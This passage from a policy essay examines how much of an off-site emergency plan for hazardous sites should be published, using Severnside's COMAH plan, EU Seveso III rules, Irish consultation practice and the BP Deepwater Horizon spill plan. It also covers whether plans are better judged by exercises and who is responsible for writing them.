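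This is a good answer where such a regulator exists. It is much weaker for the border dams, because the agency that decided what the public could see also managed the dams. It doesn't help much with America's local chemical plans either, which state commissions review but have no power under the federal Act to reject.

A competent reviewer can find faults, but someone still has to fix them. According to PEER, outside experts had already reported that the border dams needed urgent repairs. Residents might have pressed for those repairs, but they could hardly do so without knowing what the experts had found. A regulator could solve much of this problem by publishing its verdict on a plan and a deadline for fixing any faults, while keeping the plan itself confidential. It would have to word the verdict carefully, because knowing about an unrepaired fault could also help an attacker. European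 law requires less than this. Authorities must publish the date of a site's last inspection, so a resident of Kelderby could check whether the works had been inspected recently, but she would have to request the inspector's findings.

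## The case for different versions for different readers

People who want several versions of an emergency plan argue that different readers need it for different things. Severnside, an industrial area beside the estuary north-west of Bristol, has an off-site plan under Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations that covers several chemical and fuel sites. *Severnside External Emergency Plan for COMAH* (Parsons and Pillinger, 2025) describes a "fire wallet" of laminated maps that the fire commander gets on arrival, showing the entrances, hydrants, drains and main hazards. Deaf and hard-of-hearing tenants of a nearby sheltered housing scheme get a text message, because they might not hear the siren. They don't get the drainage map, which they would have no use for. Local schools have a film in which young children explain what to do.

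Secrecy becomes a question only when a detail would help both a reader and an attacker. An official may then leave it out of that reader's version, but must give a reason specific to that detail. Saying that the plan is sensitive would not be enough, but saying that the map shows which valve to break and that residents can shelter without it might be. The official therefore has to justify each page withheld, rather than residents having to justify each page they request, as supporters of restriction would prefer.

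### What European law gives each reader

The Seveso III directive comes close to putting this view into law. The authority receives the most information. Every operator must notify it of the site and its dangerous substances. The operator of an "upper-tier" site, one with the largest quantities of these substances, must also send it a safety report and, under Article 12, the information it needs to write the off-site plan. The same article gives the people concerned an early chance to comment when the authority writes or substantially changes that plan.

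*Good Practice Report* (Struckl and Wood, 2024), an inspectors' guide from the European Commission's research centre, describes what Article 14 requires for everyone else. Anyone must be able to look up basic facts about any site at any time, including online. People whom an accident at an upper-tier site could affect must receive safety instructions at least every five years without asking, as must schools, hospitals, other public buildings and neighbouring hazardous sites that an accident might set off. Anyone may also request an upper-tier site's safety report and its inventory of dangerous substances.

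Article 22 lets people request the other information that authorities hold under the directive, but authorities can refuse for the reasons in an earlier directive on environmental information, which include public security, commercial confidentiality and personal data. The authority must weigh the public interest in each case and release whatever it can separate from the sensitive part. An operator can ask the authority to withhold parts of the safety report. If the authority agrees, the public must still get an amended report, which might be a non-technical summary, covering at least the general hazards and how an accident could harm people and the environment.

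Struckl and Wood reproduce one country's form that divides the operator's information, line by line, into public and non-public parts. The common name of each substance is public, while the maximum amount and the inspector's report are non-public. The form also lists the site's "geographical location" as non-public, even though the directive requires the full address to be public. Perhaps "geographical location" here means the exact co-ordinates.

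The guide draws on meetings in 2022 with inspectors from 25 countries, which handled publication very differently. In eight countries only the operator published the information, and in eleven only public authorities did. One country had a national digital risk map with some details open to everyone and others behind a login. Another cited security and put nothing online, which is hard to reconcile with Article 14.

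### How Severnside divides its plan

Bristol City Council maintains the Severnside plan in two parts. Part One, marked "OFFICIAL", covers the general arrangements: who calls whom, who takes command, when to sound the sirens, and how to clean up. Part Two has a separate file for each site, marked "OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE", which responders can open on a private government network. Each file covers how the operator would respond, the hazards of each substance, and how the site would contain contaminated firewater.

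An index in Part One lists the page of Part Two that covers each substance, so a resident who reads it at least knows what she is missing and can ask for it by page number.

Nobody seems to have prepared Part One for the public, though. Parsons and Pillinger record that the plan went to responding agencies, and they forbid unauthorised copying. Bristol City Council's web page for residents, *Hazardous chemicals and control of major accident hazards COMAH*, mentions the plan but links only to a safety leaflet and gives an e-mail address for enquiries. Part One is openly readable on a police website, where the page for the police's own plan, *ERP 31 COMAH sites and Severnside Sirens Plan*, carries the notice "This is a Staging environment for testing purposes only". Part One includes two pages of emergency telephone numbers and the tonnage of liquefied gas at one site, although Britain's Health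 and Safety Executive counts stock volumes among the details that could help an attacker.

Other councils have deliberately published a version of their plan. Suffolk County Council's *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) External Emergency Plan* (2022), for a Calor Gas depot, is on the council's website as a "Public version" and states that it contains no personal data.

Severnside's division also doesn't justify each omission, because the marking applies to a whole file. Some of Part Two must be harmless, since the general dangers of petrol and propane are well known. Part One does give a reason for one omission. The exact locations of badger setts are confidential because badgers are a protected species. A plan that gave the same sort of reason for each missing detail about the fuel depots would be close to what supporters of this view want.

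Residents could use some of Part One. The sirens' batteries would last an estimated 25 to 45 minutes of continuous sounding, so Parsons and Pillinger suggest using them in short bursts. The council's web page tells people to stay indoors until they hear the all-clear. It doesn't warn them that the sirens may stop long before then, so someone might think the silence means it is safe and go out into the gas.

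Separate versions can also go out of date at different times. The council's page for residents lists four upper-tier sites at Severnside, while the plan lists five. The page omits Flogas, which stores liquefied petroleum gas and was added to the plan in June 2023. It still includes a fuel depot at Berwick Wood that the planners removed in January 2024 because it no longer counted as a major-hazard site, although they left it on the plan's cover. This is a practical argument for full publication, since a council would have only one document to keep up to date.

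### Ireland's abridged plans

In Ireland, residents can read an abridged version of the off-site plan, but only for a limited time. The health service, the police and the local authority write the plan together and must consult the public about it. According to the Health Service Executive's *Seveso III*, people can inspect the abridged version at named places between set dates and times. The agencies record and answer every comment, and they remove the plan from the health service's website when the consultation closes.

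The duty to reply is valuable because a resident who spots a mistake finds out what the planners thought of her comment. But she can only comment on the abridged text. If it mentions "a reception centre" without an address, she cannot point out that the building floods. A family that moves to the area the month after the consultation may see only the safety information until the next revision.

The Irish arrangement involves residents as consultees, on the assumption that they will not need the plan once they have been heard. This makes sense for checking a draft, but less so for a head teacher who wants to look something up in the plan three years later.

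### Advance information around nuclear stations

Planners for chemical accidents mostly want people to go indoors. People near a nuclear power station may have to leave, possibly for a long time, so they need to know more in advance.

British councils plan for nuclear sites under separate rules. South Gloucestershire Council, in *Emergency planning*, cites the Radiation (Emergency Preparedness and Public Information) Regulations 2019, which require a dedicated plan for each site they cover. People in the "detailed emergency planning zone", where the authorities prepare to act urgently, are entitled to be told in advance the basic facts about radiation, how they will hear of an emergency and what they should do. In some zones, households also receive stable iodine tablets, which reduce how much radioactive iodine the thyroid absorbs.

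The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long required operators to arrange for residents within about ten miles of a large reactor to get emergency information every year. The information covers how the public will be notified, what protective action the planners intend and which local stations will broadcast instructions. Operators often mail it as a booklet or calendar showing evacuation routes and reception centres. Signs and similar measures have to reach visitors, who do not get the mailing.

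At Severnside, the council would choose a reception centre on the day, depending on the wind and which buildings were free. American nuclear planners publish their reception centres and evacuation routes in advance, although an attacker could use a map of the routes to obstruct them. The planners accept that risk because families who might have to drive out at short notice need to know the way beforehand. The map would be much less useful to people who are going to shelter at home.

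### Dividing the Kelderby plan

*External emergency plans*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, lists seven items that an off-site plan must include. One of them, a warning to other countries' emergency services, is unnecessary for the Kelderby works. The other six might be divided among readers like this.

| Element of the plan | Regulator | Fire, police and ambulance | School and neighbouring warehouse | Any resident |
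|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the plan and who takes charge | Names, posts and deputies | Names and direct lines | Posts, and a number that someone answers day and night | Posts |
| Early warning and call-out | Call-out list and results of test calls | Call-out list | How the works will ring or text them | Sound of the siren and the all-clear; how long the batteries last |
| People and equipment | Full stock list and night staffing | What each service brings and where it is | Which coach firm will serve the school | Number of coaches and how soon they can arrive |
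| Help at the leak itself | Drawings of valves and pipes | The same drawings, with drains and a safe approach for each wind | Nothing | That crews hold the drawings and have visited |
| Protection outside the fence | Gas distances and the assumptions behind them | Distances, cordons and rendezvous points | When to shelter or leave, and by which door | Map of the area at risk, main scenarios, possible reception centres |
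| Messages during the accident | Draft messages | Draft messages, and who may send them | Draft messages | Draft messages |

The last row hardly varies, because its messages are meant for the public. Parents might be glad to read them early. In the Severnside draft, the police tell people not to collect their children from school because the staff will look after them, and parents are more likely to obey if they have had time to think about it.

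Some of the cells are debatable. The school learns the name of the coach firm but residents do not, so a parent would not discover that the firm's depot is downwind unless the head teacher told her. The name should go in the last column too, because it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from it, and he could probably guess it from the phone book.

It is harder to decide whether to publish the night staffing figure, because it would help both a worried parent and an attacker. She could instead get the regulator's view on whether the night shift is large enough, and the date an inspector last checked the rota. That would tell her less than the figure, and she would have to trust the inspector. The rendezvous points are easier to withhold, since a family sheltering at home has no use for them.

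Everyone at Kelderby receives the map of the area at risk, because households need to know whether they are in that area. American officials might keep such a map in a reading room.

The table has no column for journalists and researchers. They could learn a good deal by reading the residents' version for every site in the country, and they could request the rest. Some of it would be withheld, but they would get a reason for each refusal and could challenge weak reasons.

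### Whether summaries become empty

Critics of this approach expect the public version to shrink to a few reassuring sentences. Some wording in European law encourages this. For an upper-tier site, the public must receive "Confirmation that the operator is required to make adequate arrangements on site". A company can truthfully confirm that requirement without having made the arrangements, so the confirmation doesn't help readers judge how well prepared the site is.

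Bristol City Council's Severnside leaflet tells residents that "All sites have emergency procedures in place". That may well be right, but nobody outside the sites could use it to find a fault in those procedures. A statement such as "Four coaches can reach the school within forty minutes" is more useful because a parent could ring the coach firm and find out whether it is true.

The purpose of the information also tends to make it bland. Struckl and Wood say one of its main objectives is to reassure the community that the operator understands the risks and manages them properly. They also describe a choice between giving more information for transparency and giving less to avoid frightening people too much. Fear of alarming the public is not a legal ground for refusing a request, so an official who had to justify each omission could not rely on it. But officials write summaries before anyone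 has requested anything, so they can leave out an alarming fact without formally refusing to disclose it, and nobody has to defend the decision.

However, some of the summaries may be too difficult rather than too simple. Technical experts usually write them, and Struckl and Wood doubt that the public understands them. The directive requires safety instructions to be "clear and intelligible", but the countries at the meetings described no specific way of checking this. Nearly all said that they did not actively verify whether people had read and understood the information. Governments can show that they sent the information out, but there is no good evidence on how well the European versions work for their intended readers.

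A council could test its leaflet cheaply by asking twenty people at a school gate what the siren means and what they would do, then rewriting the leaflet if they got it wrong. Struckl and Wood suggest finding out how much a community knows before publishing, and asking doctors or teachers to help explain the risks. They would also give people near lower-tier sites the fuller information that the law reserves for neighbours of upper-tier ones. This seems sensible, since a gas release from a lower-tier site can also harm people nearby.

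Publishing the full plan would let a few determined readers compare it with the summary, but most people would still read only the summary, so an uninformative one would remain a problem. A regulator who holds both documents could make the same comparison and publish the result, but only if checking the summary is part of the regulator's job. Struckl and Wood explain that in countries that publish through a national website, inspectors treat the upload as proof that the operator has complied and do not check further.

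### Whether redaction grows over time

The other common complaint is that officials will remove more each time they revise a plan. They could lose their jobs for releasing a detail that turns up in an attacker's notes, but will probably never hear about it if they withhold a harmless page, so redaction is unlikely to shrink on its own.

No one appears to have measured whether it grows. Struckl and Wood describe practice in 2022 and give no figures for earlier years. They report that civil protection authorities in at least one country sometimes have security concerns and pass on only limited information to the authority that informs the public. The people who write the public version may therefore never see some of the material. Britain's "temporary" ban on public safety reports is better evidence that restrictions persist, but deciding item by item is meant to avoid blanket bans.

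Measuring how much has been removed from public plans over time would require old editions, and Ireland's practice of taking plans down makes these harder to find. For example, a resident who had only the 2026 version of a plan could not tell that evacuation routes had been removed since the 2021 version. If authorities kept every public edition online, anyone could compare them, and officials would have to expect questions about anything they removed.

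They could also give each redaction an expiry date. Bristol's planners already review the Severnside plan at least every three years, and could check then whether each reason still holds. A note beside the gap might read "location of isolation valve, withheld for security, review in 2028". This would take time that many small authorities don't have, and some would find it quicker to withhold the whole file. A national regulator could save them much of the work by setting rules for common cases, such as always removing mobile numbers and keeping siren sounds.

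Deciding item by item can miss details that are harmless separately but dangerous together. A reviewer might approve the days on which chlorine arrives at Kelderby, the hour at which the shift changes and the road that the police will close if each were considered on its own, but together they would help someone plan an attack. Struckl and Wood advise authorities to check that nobody could use the published information to do deliberate harm. That check needs to cover the whole of the finished public version, read alongside everything else the authority has released about the site.

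## The case for judging plans by exercises, not by their text

Public access to an emergency plan matters only if the plan would work, and sceptics doubt that anyone can tell this from the text. A polished plan may reassure residents and regulators without protecting anybody, and publishing such a plan would only reassure more people. The sceptics would rather judge a plan by watching responders try to carry it out.

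### Fantasy documents

The American sociologist Lee Clarke made the best-known version of this argument in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He examined plans for responding to oil spills, reactor meltdowns and nuclear attack. He concluded that these plans, which he called "fantasy documents", had no chance of succeeding but gave organisations and the public a symbol of control.

Lee Clarke spent ten days interviewing people in Alaska in the summer of 1989, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response* (2010), he recalls discovering in the public library at Valdez, where the Alaskan pipeline ends, that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry did have one, and claimed it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons. Its planners expected that, out of 4,000 barrels, skimmers would collect 1,000 from the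 water and crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore. Clarke says that none of this rested on experience. He would call a response successful if it recovered 20% of the oil, and he says nobody has ever managed that on open water. He also learned from his interviews that some of the aircraft and chemicals for treating the oil were as far away as Arizona when the Exxon Valdez spilled it.

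He thinks the planners took assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where crews can succeed, and applied them almost unchanged to a huge one. Guillén (2001), who reviewed the book, describes electricity companies doing much the same when they used their plans for storms, which they knew how to handle, as blueprints for a reactor accident. Borrowing plans in this way lets managers present something nobody understands as a risk they have under control.

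Managers who present fantasy documents as workable plans are not necessarily lying. In Guillén's summary, these documents result from conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, protest groups and the press, and no single group controls the result. Clarke and Perrow, writing about the abandoned Shoreham nuclear station, argue that organisations use such plans to justify complex systems to themselves as well as to outsiders.

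To judge whether a plan is symbolic, a reader can ask where its figures come from and whether anyone has achieved them at the scale the plan requires. Suppose the planners at Kelderby expect to evacuate the school in forty minutes because the last fire drill went well. In a fire drill the children only walk to the playground, so the drill doesn't show how long it would take to get them onto coaches in a cloud of chlorine. Wrong telephone numbers are a weaker sign that a plan is symbolic, because a clerk could correct them all without making the plan more workable.

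Guillén mainly criticises Clarke for wavering over how much harm these documents do. In some places Clarke treats them as having no effect on how an organisation behaves. Towards the end of the book he argues that they make people less vigilant, and that prevention may suffer if staff believe a good plan is in place. Guillén suspects the second view is right, which would mean that a bad plan can be worse than none. Clarke doesn't dismiss all planning, though, and he discusses several disasters in which realistic plans reduced the harm.

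### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded while working on BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven men died, and oil poured into the sea until BP shut the well on 15 July. The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), had approved BP's 582-page regional spill response plan the year before.

BP's oil spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses, sea otters and seals among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, although none of them lives there. It also recommended calling Peter Lutz, a sea turtle expert who had died in 2005. *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*, an Associated Press analysis published by The Christian Science Monitor, reports these errors and several dead telephone numbers. *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, by PEER, the campaign group that later sued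 over the border dams, reports that the web address for one of BP's main equipment suppliers led to a Japanese home-shopping site.

The planning figures were less newsworthy than the walruses but more serious. The table compares some of those figures with what happened, using the Associated Press analysis and the U.S. Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review* (2011).

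| | On paper | In the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| Flow from a blowout | 250,000 barrels a day in the regional plan; 162,000 in BP's separate plan for this well | About 60,000 barrels a day at first |
| Skimming | Contractors' capacity of almost 492,000 barrels a day | Skimmers removed about 3% of the oil |
| Duration | 30 days, as the rules required | Almost three months |
| Oil reaching Louisiana | 21% chance within a month | A sheen reached the Mississippi delta in nine days |

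BP had therefore planned for about four times the actual flow and still could not cope. *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010), a post on the law blog Legal Planet, gives BP some credit for its worst-case scenario, which was more realistic than the one in the federal environmental analysis. The problem was BP's claims about how it could respond to such a spill. According to its planning figures, its contractors' skimmers could collect eight times the oil that was coming out, but the U.S. Coast Guard's reviewers judged the standard behind those figures "highly inaccurate and unreliable". A five-mile safety zone around the well also hampered skimming where the oil surfaced.

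The most successful method was capturing oil at the well, which accounted for about 17% of the total. Engineers designed and built the capture devices after the blowout had begun, and the rules had not required BP to plan for anything similar. According to a government staff paper quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well oil spill*, BP had "no available, tested technique" for stopping a deepwater blowout other than drilling a relief well, which is slow. Associated Press' *Rule change helped BP on Gulf project* (2010) reported that MMS had also excused some projects in 2008 from filing a detailed blowout scenario, and that this one qualified.

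BP's competitors had planned no better. In June 2010 a committee of the House of Representatives obtained the plans of BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. Henry Waxman told a hearing that the same consultancy had written all five and that four discussed walruses (*Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman*, 2010). Four of the companies used the same sentence about an undersea blowout that nobody could control, promising to "assemble a team of technical experts". Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing, said the plans overlapped by 90%. He added that two more of the plans gave a telephone number for the same dead expert (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, transcript of *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future*, 2013).

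Rex Tillerson, the head of ExxonMobil, replied that the plans looked alike because the companies shared boats, booms and skimmers. That is a fair defence of the shared text, since it would be wasteful for every company to keep its own fleet. But all five relied on one spill contractor and on the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant (a chemical that breaks up oil) stored in Mississippi. Someone reading only Chevron's plan could not have known how many other companies were counting on the same equipment. The committee's leaders wrote to the other four companies to ask what was left for them while the contractor was busy with BP's spill, according to the Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming's *Waxman, Markey, Stupak Question Oil Companies on Spill Response Plans* (2010).

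Another congressman asked Tillerson how ExxonMobil could handle the 166,000 barrels a day in its own worst case when the industry was failing to handle 40,000. Tillerson said that when such things happen, "we are not well equipped to deal with them". He explained that the plan included the figure because the government required the company to calculate it. The exchange is a clear illustration of Clarke's argument.

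### Who had read it before April 2010

Hardly anyone outside BP, its consultants and MMS seems to have read the plan. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found that MMS did not provide for public comment on companies' response plans or publish the plans after approving them. MMS had shared only a few of the Gulf plans with other federal agencies.

The Coast Guard had the right to comment on any plan under a 2007 agreement with MMS, but it had not commented on BP's. Many of the Coast Guard staff whom the reviewers interviewed had never seen the plan, although they held senior posts in the spill response. This weakens the case for restricting plans to authorities and responders, because people with access to a plan may not read it.

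MMS, the only authority that read the plan, had reasons to be lenient. It collected the government's revenue from offshore drilling as well as regulating its safety, and the Commission thought that revenue had often taken priority over safety. MMS was also short of money and technical expertise.

The plan became public during the spill. On 6 June, Denison (2010) wrote in *Another BP leak* that Karen Dalton Beninato, a New Orleans writer, had obtained a copy and posted it online. Two days later he added that it was also on the MMS website, though he did not know how long it had been there.

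### What the BP case proves

One lesson from the case is that the text of a plan is worthless as evidence. The Coast Guard's reviewers found that BP's plans met the federal rules, and that on paper its arrangements should have been enough to contain the oil and prevent any significant environmental damage. A regulator had approved the plans, but they were wrong on the most important point, whether BP could contain the oil.

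Supporters of publication draw nearly the opposite lesson, because outsiders found a great deal wrong with the plan once they had it. Richard Denison, a scientist with the Environmental Defense Fund, compared BP's toxicity figures for its main dispersants with those of the Environmental Protection Agency. BP's figures made the chemicals look up to ten times less poisonous to fish and shrimp. He later suggested that the figures might differ because the agency tests the dispersant mixed with oil. He also corrected Beninato, who had written that the plan indicated no toxicity tests had been done. Outside readers make mistakes too, but they can correct one another in public. On this view, a marine biologist with a copy in 2009 would have quickly seen that the walruses did not belong in the plan.

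She probably would have, but it is less clear that this would have helped. BP could have removed the walruses, replaced the dead turtle expert and resubmitted the plan with the same skimmers. PEER made the more useful criticism, that the plan's nearly 600 pages contained nothing on how to stop a deepwater blowout. But PEER read the plan when oil was already in the Gulf and everyone knew which chapter to look for. Noticing a missing chapter before an accident takes a better reader, and as the American chemical plans show, a plan may have no readers at all. BP also left out the calculation behind its figure of 250,000 barrels a day, so even an expert could not have checked it.

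Still, someone who knew the history of oil spills could have challenged the skimming capacity from the text alone. Clarke had been making the same complaint about Alaska for years. Reading plans can therefore be useful, but the regulator's method, which checked whether each required part was present and correct by the rules, could miss a hopeless plan. Publication would have given an independent expert a chance to catch the largest error. Proving how much the skimmers could collect, though, would have required testing them at sea.

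The official inquiries also considered the text of plans important. The Commission wanted plans opened to public comment before approval and published afterwards, and it wanted the Coast Guard and other agencies to check that companies could do what they had promised. The Coast Guard's reviewers proposed a confidential version for the government and a redacted one for the public, with enough data in the plans to verify the flow rate independently.

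### What an exercise can reveal

Live exercises are important for finding weaknesses in off-site plans, according to *Emergency Planning for Chemical Accident Hazards*, the Major Accident Hazards Bureau's summary of a 2012 workshop of European inspectors. Desktop exercises, held around a table, are more common because they are cheaper and easier to organise, and they help people understand their roles. The inspectors thought planners should use both, perhaps working out the logistics in a desktop exercise first.

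At Kelderby, a live exercise would expose problems that a desktop exercise would miss. At the desktop exercise, the council's officer says "I ring the coach firm", and everyone moves on to the next item. In a live exercise at two in the morning, she rings and nobody answers. The siren sounds, but an observer at the far end of the new housing estate cannot hear it over the wind. The shift supervisor shuts the valve in time but has nobody free to meet the fire engines at the gate. The plan's text might still be correct on all these points, because it names the right firm, siren and person.

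Evaluators can use such observations to grade an exercise. In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency sends evaluators to exercises around nuclear power stations to watch how state and local authorities perform. They treat failures that cast doubt on the authorities' ability to protect residents as more serious than others. Residents learn more from these grades than from a plan's assurance that a siren exists.

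An exercise would have exposed BP's problem only if the players had questioned the claimed skimming capacity of 492,000 barrels a day, or had sent boats out in ordinary Gulf weather and measured what they could do. Otherwise, a player in a desktop exercise could have announced that skimmers with that capacity were on their way, and the imaginary spill would soon have been under control.

### Whether to publish the results

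The American nuclear reports are public, which shows that reports on off-site exercises can be published. In Europe, the workshop found that authorities in every country wrote a report after testing an off-site plan. They followed up major faults but did not usually repeat the test that had revealed them. Publication would be most useful in these cases, because a parent who had read that the coaches failed to arrive in a March exercise could ask in September whether the test had been repeated.

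The case against publication is stronger for exercise results than for most of the plan. A report that the night shift cannot both shut the valve and guard the gate reveals a confirmed weakness to an attacker. Publication could also make the exercises worse, because a works manager who fears bad coverage in the local newspaper may pick an easier scenario next time. An AI developer that published its drills would face the same temptation.

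Delaying some details would deal with much of the security problem. Within a few weeks of an exercise, the council could publish its date and scenario, who took part, who graded them, how many faults the graders found, and a deadline for fixing each one. It could describe the faults once a second test had shown that the responders had fixed them. The council would also have to report any missed deadline, though perhaps without details. But it should tell residents at once about any fault they need to allow for, such as a siren they cannot hear, even if the fault is embarrassing.

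An exercise report has to describe the scenario. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether "the exercise was successful" means that crews coped with a ruptured tank at night or with a minor leak on a weekday morning.

### Exercises that are bound to succeed

Defenders of written plans reply that an exercise can be as much for show as a document. The organisers choose the accident, the hour and the weather, and usually tell everyone in advance. A school evacuation will go well if the coaches are already waiting outside, but this doesn't show whether they would arrive in time in a real accident.

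European authorities generally take exercise scenarios from the operator's own safety report, and may not choose the worst one. Inspectors use a checklist to assess whether exercises are challenging and allow for safety systems failing. They also check whether exercises "focus on controllable events", apparently as a merit. That focus makes sense for training a fire crew, but it would rule out a blowout like Macondo, which nobody could control for months. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began requiring more varied scenarios for nuclear exercises in 2011, partly because the old ones had become so predictable that responders could guess what was coming.

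An exercise can also be evaluated honestly and still lead to no change. After a national oil spill exercise in 2002, the Coast Guard's evaluators wrote that recording a lesson was not enough, and that someone must change the plan and then test the change. The reviewers of the 2010 response found that the Coast Guard had still repeated past mistakes. A review of a 2007 spill in San Francisco Bay had advised the Coast Guard not to release estimates of a spill's size until it was fairly sure of them. In 2010 the public heard estimates of 1,000 and then 5,000 barrels a day, when the well was releasing about 60,000. Cabinet members who became closely involved were unfamiliar with how spill responses work, and the reviewers noted that officials at that level had shown little interest in the exercises.

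In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, Birkland (2009) extends Clarke's term "fantasy documents" to the reports that officials write after disasters. He argues that officials often write these reports to prove that somebody has done something, and that it is hard to test whether anyone has learned anything. Birkland writes about real disasters, but an exercise report could easily serve the same purpose.

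A regulator could make an exercise harder to stage-manage by choosing the scenario and the time, giving no notice, and repeating the parts that failed. This would cost more and annoy many people, especially at any school involved. Exercises would still not cover the largest accidents, because no regulator will let a company release 60,000 barrels of oil a day into the Gulf to measure how much its skimmers collect. For those accidents, someone has to read the plan and check where its numbers came from.

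## Who should write the off-site plan and answer for it

The company that runs a hazardous site usually knows best what could go wrong there, but only public authorities have the power to close a public road or evacuate a school. Those authorities get much of their information about the site's hazards from the company. A good off-site plan needs both the company's knowledge and the authorities' powers, and governments have tried several ways of combining them.

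In Britain and the European Union, the operator writes the on-site plan and a public authority writes the off-site plan. Around American nuclear power stations, the operator and the state and local governments write separate plans, and federal agencies judge whether those plans are good enough for the reactor to run. American oil companies write their own spill response plans, which apply wherever the oil goes, and submit them to a federal regulator.

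### Britain's two authors

Under *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, the operator of a new upper-tier site must write its on-site plan within a reasonable time before it starts operating. It must first consult its workers, the emergency services, the environment and health agencies and, in most cases, the council. By the same date it must give the council the information needed for the off-site plan. The council then has six months to write that plan, or up to nine if the regulator agrees in writing. In the West Midlands, according to Birmingham City Council, the fire service writes the off-site plan.

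A new site can therefore open before its off-site plan exists without the company or the council breaking the regulations. If the Kelderby works sent its information to the council in March and started up in April, it could store chlorine until September with an on-site plan for the valve but no off-site plan for the school.

The regulator can exempt the council from writing a plan if it concludes from the safety report that the site couldn't cause a major accident hazard beyond its boundary, but it must give its reasons in writing. HSE allows about four months to handle such a request, so a council seeking an exemption for a new site could spend most of its six months waiting.

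Both authors must review and test their plans at least every three years. The council cannot test much without the police, fire and ambulance services, and HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* lists their duty to co-operate in these tests among the changes made in 2015. Each author must also take reasonable steps to put its plan into effect without delay when a major accident happens, or when something goes out of control that could reasonably be expected to lead to one.

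The operator can end up paying for both plans, because the council may charge it the reasonable cost of writing, reviewing and testing the off-site plan, including getting other services to take part. The invoice must set out the work done, and if the operator doesn't pay, the council can recover the money only as a civil debt. The Environment Agency has proposed an hourly charge under the same regulation for its own work on off-site plans. Making the operator pay seems fair, since its site is the reason the plan is needed. It also gives councils less reason to say they cannot afford a plan, although a small council may still struggle to find anyone who knows how to write one.

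The law is much harder on a negligent operator than on a negligent council. The regulator may shut a site whose operator has not sent in required information, and must shut one whose measures for preventing or limiting accidents are seriously deficient. It has no similar power when the council's plan is late. Breaking the regulations is a criminal offence punishable by up to two years in prison. The regulations protect the regulator from prosecution for its own failures but do not protect councils in the same way. But a fine would take money from a council that may have missed the deadline because it had too little.

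The regulator can also be lenient. HSE's *Planned external emergency plan tests under COMAH during the coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* set out a policy of agreeing to councils' requests to postpone tests, even though going more than three years without one could be a breach. This was sensible because the people who would have taken part were busy responding to the pandemic.

In Ireland, the three public bodies that share responsibility for writing the off-site plan must report on this work to the Health and Safety Authority within two months of the end of each year. The regulator therefore has a yearly chance to notice a missing plan, but each body may assume that another is writing it.

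### Missing plans in Europe

Public authorities in Europe have often failed to write or test the off-site plans they are required to produce. Amec Foster Wheeler's *Analysis and summary of Member States' reports* (2017) found that an average of 88% of upper-tier sites had an off-site plan at the end of 2014, down from 93% in the previous reporting period. It suggests that the number of sites might have grown faster than authorities could write plans for them. The deadlines for some newly classified sites had also not yet arrived.

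The European Commission reported a partial recovery for 2015 to 2018. The latest figures are in the Commission's *The implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025).

| Period | Upper-tier sites with an off-site plan | Sites with neither a plan nor an exemption | Share of plans tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | 93% | Not separately reported | 73% |
| 2012–2014 | 88% | 407 sites without a plan | 75% |
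| 2015–2018 | 91%, plus 4% exempt | 5%, or more than 200 sites | 77% |
| 2019–2022 | 96%, including exempt sites | 4% | 79% |

These percentages are not directly comparable. The 407 sites without a plan in 2014 were about 8% of the 5,018 upper-tier sites, which implies coverage of about 92%, so the figure of 88% may be an average of national percentages. The latest figure of 96% includes exempt sites. Counted the same way, the previous figure would have been 95%, so coverage has barely improved. Some of the remaining 4% may be reporting mistakes.

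The European Commission says testing declined in 2019 to 2022, although the table shows a small rise. The earlier percentage may have been a share of all upper-tier sites, including those without a plan. National authorities mostly blamed the pandemic for missed tests. Some also lacked staff or money, as many local committees in the United States did, and some had not received information they needed.

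A council might understandably put the work off. Across the whole EU, the accidents that countries reported from these sites over the four years killed one person beyond the site boundary. An official with a hundred families waiting for housing will also hear few complaints about an untested plan for a chlorine release.

When a plan is missing, the national government has to answer to the EU for it, even if a company or a local authority caused the delay. The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule in *European Commission v Kingdom of Spain* (2010). In December 2007, 94 of the 280 Spanish sites that needed an off-site plan had none. Spain argued that the directive then in force set deadlines for operators but none for the authorities, and that some operators had not supplied the necessary information.

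The judges rejected both arguments. They reasoned that a duty an authority could postpone for ever would be meaningless, so the authority had to write the plan within a reasonable period of receiving the operator's information. The last operators should have supplied that information by February 2002, and Spain should have made any that missed the date supply it.

Spain had to pay the costs of the case but no fine. The judgment came three years after the Commission's first formal letter. StrategicRISK's *There are no emergency plans to cover major accidents* reported that 24 sites still had no plan six months after the judgment. By then the Commission was threatening to ask the court for financial penalties. Outside pressure apparently got many of the plans written, but people living near the last 24 sites had waited more than eight years past the operators' deadline.

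### Joint approval around American reactors

After the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, the United States made off-site planning a condition of running a nuclear power station. Part of a reactor core had melted, and state officials had to decide at short notice whether to evacuate people. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted rules under which a new reactor could not get a full operating licence unless the NRC was reasonably sure that people nearby could and would be protected in an emergency.

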